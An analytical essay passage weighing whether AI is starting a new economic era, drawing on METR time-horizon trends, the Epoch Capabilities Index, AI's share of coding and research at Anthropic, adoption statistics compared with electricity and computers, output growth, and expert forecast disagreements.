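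If a new era were starting, measures of AI capability should speed up before measures of adoption or output. The most widely used measure of capability comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks hard enough to take skilled people two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

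In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. The horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), about three and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), and three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023). It doubled about every four and a half months between GPT-4 and Mythos, although METR corrected some of its methods during that period.

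In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse used METR's earlier estimate of a doubling time of about seven months. They suggested that AI might take over many tasks that take up to a month within three to six years, between 2028 and 2031. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working month in the first half of 2027.

The shorter doubling time is consistent with an acceleration, but it is only one change of pace, and the trend has reached the limit of what the test can measure. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A system that succeeds half the time may save an expert a lot of effort if failures are easy to spot, but very little if the expert must check everything. The doubling time would have to keep falling on longer and messier tasks, and at higher success rates, to support the claim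 that a new era was beginning.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test. According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since April 2024 it has risen fairly steadily at about 14 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. Between GPT-5 and Astra it rose only slightly faster, at about 16 points a year.

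This doesn't match Amodei's impression that progress had sped up sharply since the summer of 2026. He may have been describing models inside his company, which no public index covers, or the change may be too recent to show in the index. A steady rise in the index also doesn't mean that every kind of progress is steady, because Epoch's scale shows a quantity that multiplies every year as a straight line. By the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, 14 points are equivalent to a ninefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency. An upward bend over several years would be better evidence of an acceleration, and the one clear bend so far came in 2024.

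### How much AI research AI does

In the growth models, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI begins inside AI companies, so their records might show a new era first. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

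In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Despite the reported increase, Anthropic had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development.

These findings can all be true. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half planning, testing and talking to colleagues. If AI does four-fifths of the coding and this takes none of the engineer's time, five days' work takes three, and the engineer can do about 1.7 times as much. Similarly, if 26 per cent of all research work took no human time, people could do about 1.35 times as much. Supervising and correcting the AI would reduce both gains. Having AI write most of the code therefore changes how people work a great deal,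 but does not by itself produce the acceleration that the models describe.

By the same arithmetic, the pace could double only after Claude took over about half of the work, unless it also did the work much better than people. If Claude's share kept rising as fast as it did between February and August, it would pass half around February 2027. If the loop is strong, the pace of research should then begin to change noticeably. If the share kept rising but the pace hardly changed, that would suggest weak links, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or of people able to judge the results.

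### Adoption

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Few products have spread so fast. The number can't keep doubling for long, since the last figure was already about a seventh of the world's internet users.

American businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The share that told the US Census Bureau they used it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in the eight months to mid-2026. If the share kept rising at that rate, six percentage points a year, half of businesses would use AI by around 2031.

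The table compares these figures with earlier technologies in the United States.

| Technology | Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, on sale from 1882 | Share of factories' mechanical power | About 5% in 1899 | Over half in 1919 |
| Electricity, on sale from 1882 | Homes connected | 8% in 1907 | 68% in 1930 |
| Personal computers, from the 1970s | Homes with a computer | 8% in 1984 | 51% in 2000 |
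| Generative AI, widely used from 2022 | Adults under 65 who use it | 39% in 2024 | – |
| AI of any kind | Businesses that use it | 18% in late 2025 | 22% in mid-2026 |

The generative AI figure for adults comes from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They found that people adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. At work, it spread about as fast as the personal computer.

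These comparisons make AI look somewhat faster than it was. AI has spread quickly partly because earlier technologies were already widespread. A family that wanted electric light had to pay someone to wire the house, and a new computer in 1984 cost thousands of dollars, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the survey counted someone who used AI once a week the same as someone who used it all day. Its results imply, they point out, that AI was assisting with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The number of users was therefore a poor guide to how much work had changed, just as the number of factories with at least one electric motor would have been in 1900.

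The number of AI users could rise whether AI is a normal technology or the start of a new era. The share of work that AI does from start to finish and the number of firms that reorganise around it would better distinguish between these possibilities, but there is no long official series for either measure yet. Available figures show very wide use by individuals and much less change in businesses.

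### Output

World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 2019, close to its average since 1973. American output per hour has grown by about 2 per cent a year. Both rates are far below what a century of progress in a decade would produce.

The adoption figures make this unsurprising. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that AI use at the level found in the 2024 survey would raise labour productivity by less than 1 per cent in total. Ordinary booms and recessions would hide such a small gain. By 2026 the gain could have been several times larger and still have been hard to separate from other influences on productivity.

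In a new era, growth in world output would have to rise above its past range and stay there. Growth averaged 4.9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, the best quarter-century on record, when population was growing much faster than now. Several years above 5 per cent would therefore be remarkable, unless the world was recovering from a recession. One such year would not be enough, since output grew by over 6 per cent in 2021 as businesses reopened after the pandemic.

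Ordinary growth today is still weak evidence against a new era, because output figures can confirm that an era has begun but are poor at detecting it early. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) estimates that steam power's contribution to British productivity growth peaked only after 1850. An economist watching output in 1800 would have seen little sign of the engine's later effect.

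AI's effects might show up sooner than steam's did, because firms can copy software far faster than they could build steam engines. If growth rose to 22 per cent a year within a decade, it would have to gain about two percentage points a year on average, and the rise would be visible within three or four years of starting. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that waiting for certainty would leave too little time to prepare, and the history of steam supports their argument.

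### How far forecasters disagree

People looking at the same evidence give very different dates. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has AI overtake the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors considered the scenario plausible, but their median dates were somewhat later. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used a doubling time of four to four and a half months for METR's time horizons.

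The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80 per cent that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records on past forecasting questions.

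Some of this gap of more than twenty years comes from definitions. The institute's version of AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, which is much harder than writing better software. The rest comes largely from disagreement over whether skill at programming will quickly lead to the other abilities. AI Futures expects it to, because AI programmers would speed up AI research. Someone who expects those abilities to need their own data, experiments and years of practical experience will give much later dates from the same METR chart.

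The institute also checks forecasts against outcomes, and says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. That is a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but not necessarily by the same amount for economic changes. The experts could underestimate how fast test scores rise and still be right about how long firms take to change.
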